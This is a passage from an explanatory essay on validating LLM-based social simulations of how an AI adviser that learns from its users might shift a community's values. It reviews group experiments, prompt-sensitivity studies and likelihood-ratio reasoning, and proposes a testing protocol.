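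On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after all three switches they could test. Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions had a negative effect on all six measures of variety, but only two effects were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people use the chatbot for without changing their beliefs. A drop after a switch also does not show that the new version had learned from its users' earlier opinions, which is the other half of the loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

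### Groups of people and agents

Other experiments have put language models into groups with people, as fellow members instead of advisers. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired members wrote their descriptions separately, then saw each other's and a score for how similar the two were.

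In a group without agents, the final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.70. The figure was 8% higher with three agents, 23% lower with eight, and 15% lower with twelve. With eighteen, it was 0.73.

People and agents agreed about equally well whether the group had three agents or eighteen, but they settled on different descriptions. Typical words in the final descriptions were "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "square" with eighteen. The agents all ran on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so they started with similar descriptions. They also changed their descriptions less than people did. People in the group with eighteen agents adopted the agents' way of describing the shape but were less satisfied with the result than people in the group with three.

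In a value-equilibrium test, the adviser's prior is part of what the researcher wants to study, because real residents would also be exposed to it and it could affect them. The simulated residents' prior is a source of error. If one model plays both roles, the run mixes the effect being studied with that error.

This experiment is small, with only three agents in one condition and six people in another. The thresholds also depend on the model. When a weaker version of Qwen played the eight agents, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, apparently because the agents no longer kept to consistent descriptions.

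Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, tested something closer to an opinion by filling a grid of 25 positions with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. Polarisation, measured as the variance of stances scored −1, 0 or 1, ended at 0.45 with people, 0.36 with Grok 4 Fast agents, and 0.20 with an equal mixture of the two.

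Gaubert and colleagues ran the human grid and the mixed grid only once each. They ran the agents' grid 21 times, and the human result falls inside the 95% confidence interval for the agents' average (0.22 to 0.49). The prompt's wording made a larger difference. When they asked agents for their own opinion instead of the group's, final polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), participants on a similar grid rewrote a story about a man, his cat and a lost key for 25 rounds. GPT-4o's stories were the most varied at first but drifted towards cosmic themes and became more alike. People kept the man, the cat and the key in their stories. The grid that mixed people with GPT-4o agents started with less variety than the agents' grid and ended with more than any other.

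In both grid experiments, the mixed group finished outside the range between the human group and the agents' group. If this is common, a researcher can't predict how an AI will affect a town by studying people and agents separately and averaging the results. None of these experiments retrained the AI on what the group had produced, so they don't show what would happen in the full feedback loop.

### What twenty matching reruns are worth

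Suppose 20 reruns of the town, from different starting opinions, all end with support for a ban on cages. The end point may be truth-tracking, because the residents responded to good reasons. Or the model prior may favour the ban. To compare two explanations, divide the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. This likelihood ratio measures how far the result should shift the odds between them. If the reruns had a 0.8 chance of agreeing under either explanation, the ratio is

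*0.8 / 0.8 = 1*

and the odds don't change. Another thousand matching reruns wouldn't help if both explanations predicted them equally well.

Other comparisons can change the odds. The table also includes the explanation that the end point is self-reinforcing and lasts only because the adviser keeps repeating the residents' opinions to them. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | If residents follow good reasons | If the model prior decides | If feedback alone decides |
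|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 reruns agree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The end point survives when the researcher removes the adviser | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unrelated models reach the same end point | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The end point reverses when the better arguments switch sides | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Removing the adviser is a good test for feedback. An end point is eight times as likely to survive the removal if residents follow good reasons as it is if the end point depends on feedback alone. But this test can't distinguish good reasons from the model prior, because the residents keep their prior after the adviser is gone.

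The result from unrelated models favours good reasons over the model prior by a factor of 2, and the result from switching the arguments does so by a factor of 6. If all four results occurred, and were independent under each explanation, the researcher could multiply the ratios. Together, the results would favour good reasons by a factor of 12 over the model prior and 96 over feedback alone. The comparison is useful because it can also count against truth-tracking. If the end point had stayed the same when the arguments switched sides, that result would have favoured the model prior over good reasons by 0.9 to 0.4.

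The ratio for unrelated models may be too high, since models from different companies make many of the same errors. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. If, under the model-prior explanation, shared errors raised the chance of different models agreeing from 0.35 to 0.6, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.2, and the combined factor from 12 to 7.

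Before switching which side gets the better arguments, a researcher has to know which arguments are better. People on both sides of the farming debate could rate a large collection of them in advance. A language model shouldn't do the rating, because it may give higher ratings to arguments for the side it is already biased towards. In half the reruns, the adviser and residents would receive strong arguments for a ban and weak ones against it, and in the other half the reverse. The strong and weak arguments should match in length, tone and number, so that residents can't just follow the more confident side. Even if the residents' conclusions clearly reversed when the arguments were switched, this would show only that they respond to what people consider good reasons, which may fall short of the moral truth.

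### How much the wording matters

Researchers must also check that the result doesn't depend on how the prompts present the same information. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents. They gave each agent the same persona, a strategic player seeking the highest payoff, but wrote it as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. They also varied the description of the game and the layout of the record of earlier rounds. The accompanying table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, with 30 runs of each version.

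| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2's agents cooperated 98% of the time with the plain paragraph and 23% of the time with the bullet list. A researcher who tried only one format could have concluded that such agents nearly always cooperate or that they seldom do, depending on the format. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The layout of the record, for example, had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2.

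Testing agents one at a time would have hidden much of this sensitivity. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also magnified the effect for Claude and Gemini but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents kept fixed political positions and chose whom to answer. Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points into prose left 99.7% of the agents' choices to post, reply or stay silent unchanged. But agents chose the same agent to answer only 55% of the time, and the network became less divided along political lines. A change of format could similarly alter who talks to whom in the town, and so which arguments reach the dairy farmers.

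An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports a 76-point effect of persona format, but the experiments overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. The paper recommends modest checks for a simulation that only suggests ideas, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that guides policy. Like SILICA's grades of evidence, this scheme treats a result that holds for one prompt and one model as exploratory. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a result can survive every rewording and still be wrong about people.

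### A protocol

No published study appears to combine all the checks that a value-equilibrium test needs. A full version could proceed as follows.

1. Verify the starting values. Give the agents opinions from a real survey, including how those opinions go together. Before the agents meet one another or the adviser, measure what they answer and what they argue.

2. Use several model families, and give the residents and the adviser different ones. Then swap the roles, as in the table of models A and B, to measure how much of the adviser's apparent influence comes from shared preferences.

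3. Compare three towns. One has no adviser, another has an adviser that keeps repeating the first survey, and the last has an adviser that learns from every new survey. The difference between the second town and the first is the effect of advice. The difference between the last town and the second is the effect of feedback.

4. Run enough starting points to find small basins of attraction, such as the 59 needed for a basin that holds 5% of starts, and repeat some of them to measure chance.

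5. Reword the prompts. Change the format of the personas, the order of the options and the layout of the memories, and report the full range of end points instead of the average.

6. Switch the better arguments from one side to the other.

7. Run the same three conditions with small groups of people, and record the simulation's predictions before the groups meet.

8. Predict changes in real values that happen after the models' training data ends.

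Software can make the comparison of the three towns more precise. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that copies a run up to a chosen moment and continues it in several branches. The branches start with the same residents, memories and history, so a researcher could add an adviser to one and compare it with the others. The researcher would still need to run each branch several times, since chance affects word choice after the split.

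SOCIOVERSE2 uses "human–AI co-evolution" to mean collaboration between researchers and the AI agents that help them run studies. Its published case studies do not include an adviser that learns from the simulated population. However, the platform feeds each step's behaviour into the next step's environment, so a researcher could add such an adviser to that environment.

Comparing branches also removes some of the models' errors. If a model makes every town 10 points too favourable to a ban, the difference between two towns is still correct. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the models' shared error was the same in every country, so it disappeared from comparisons between countries. But the average error was only slightly smaller for differences between countries (17 percentage points) than for single countries (20). Where the data were sufficient to tell, nearly two thirds of the differences were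 wrong by more than 10 points. And if simulated residents defer too much to advisers, comparing branches won't remove that error, because it affects only the towns with an adviser.

The human experiment could extend Glickman and Sharot's design to opinions and to more than one round of feedback. For example, a researcher could divide 720 people into 60 groups of 12 and randomly assign 20 groups to each condition. The groups would discuss an unfamiliar question, such as whether to allow meat grown from cells, over several sessions. In the feedback condition, the adviser would learn each group's latest opinions between sessions. The researcher should compare people with agents on both their individual responses to each piece of advice and their groups' final opinions, because a simulation can match every average and still predict the effect of a change in the wrong direction.

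Testing a simulation on events that happened after its model's training data ended guards against contamination. SOCIOVERSE2 tried this with economic surveys. In one simulation, 300 firms answered the monthly questions behind an index of US manufacturing. Over the 32 months after the training data ended, the simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would stay the same each month. The simulation correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall 59% of the time, against 52% for a forecast based on market expectations, but that is only about two more months predicted correctly.

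A simulation of US consumer confidence did better, with an average error of 2.7 points compared with 3.5 for the best statistical method, but the test covered only three months. Each month's forecast also started partly from the previous month's official figure, which kept errors from building up. A simulated town that runs for ten years without new surveys would not get that correction.

Values change more slowly than consumer confidence, so a forecast of no change is even harder to beat. The researcher should choose questions on which opinion is likely to move, fix the model version in advance, and predict differences between places as well as national trends. If the feedback matters, communities that rely heavily on AI advice should change differently from similar ones that don't. The communities may also differ in other ways, so this comparison would support the randomised experiment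 but could not replace it.

The full protocol would need 1,593 runs to cover every combination of three adviser conditions, three families of residents, three wordings and 59 starting points, before any repeats or switched arguments. At the speed of the 50-agent world that Alisch and colleagues built, the runs would take almost 13 years one after another. A researcher would have to begin with much simpler towns and save the detailed ones for the conditions that look most informative.

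### Can better simulations solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether this effort is likely to succeed. Anthis and colleagues argue that it is, citing GPT-4's success at predicting the results of survey experiments and noting that most studies have used only a few of the available methods for improving accuracy. They recommend using simulations now for pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms, and expect broader uses as models improve.

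Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, are more sceptical. Agent-based models are simulations of many interacting individuals, and researchers struggled to validate them long before language models existed. In Ye and colleagues' summary of the argument, language models may make agents behave more realistically but bring new uncertainties, including opaque reasoning, cultural bias, randomness and sensitivity to prompts. The 2026 journal version is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

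The two sides agree on many of the faults. Anthis and colleagues themselves list bias, sycophancy and a lack of diversity, and also call for more testing against human data. The two sides disagree about whether better models and methods will remove these faults, and about how well success on one kind of task predicts success on another. Much of the evidence Anthis and colleagues cite concerns individuals who answer questions or take part in short experiments. Larooij and Törnberg focus on whole populations, where small errors can spread from agent to agent.

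*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) distinguishes problems in how researchers use the models, which better design can fix, from limits of the models themselves. A missing control condition is a problem of use. Alienness is harder to classify. Anthis and colleagues use the term for a model that gives human-like answers by a process unlike human thought. Such a model could do well on familiar experiments and fail when conditions change. Anthis and colleagues consider this problem tractable too, but suggest no quick remedy.

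The sceptics currently have the stronger case on value-equilibrium tests. A society that has spent years with an AI trained on its own changing opinions is a new condition, and existing experiments provide little evidence on whether simulated people would respond to it as real people do. SOCIOVERSE2 acknowledges a similar limit, that researchers can't check a simulated alternative history against events that never happened. In the pilot studies that Anthis and colleagues recommend, a simulated town could still help researchers choose which questions, advisers and group sizes to test with people. If its predictions about those groups repeatedly turned out right, including when an adviser's feedback changed the outcome, the sceptics would have a reason to trust it with longer periods that no experiment can cover.
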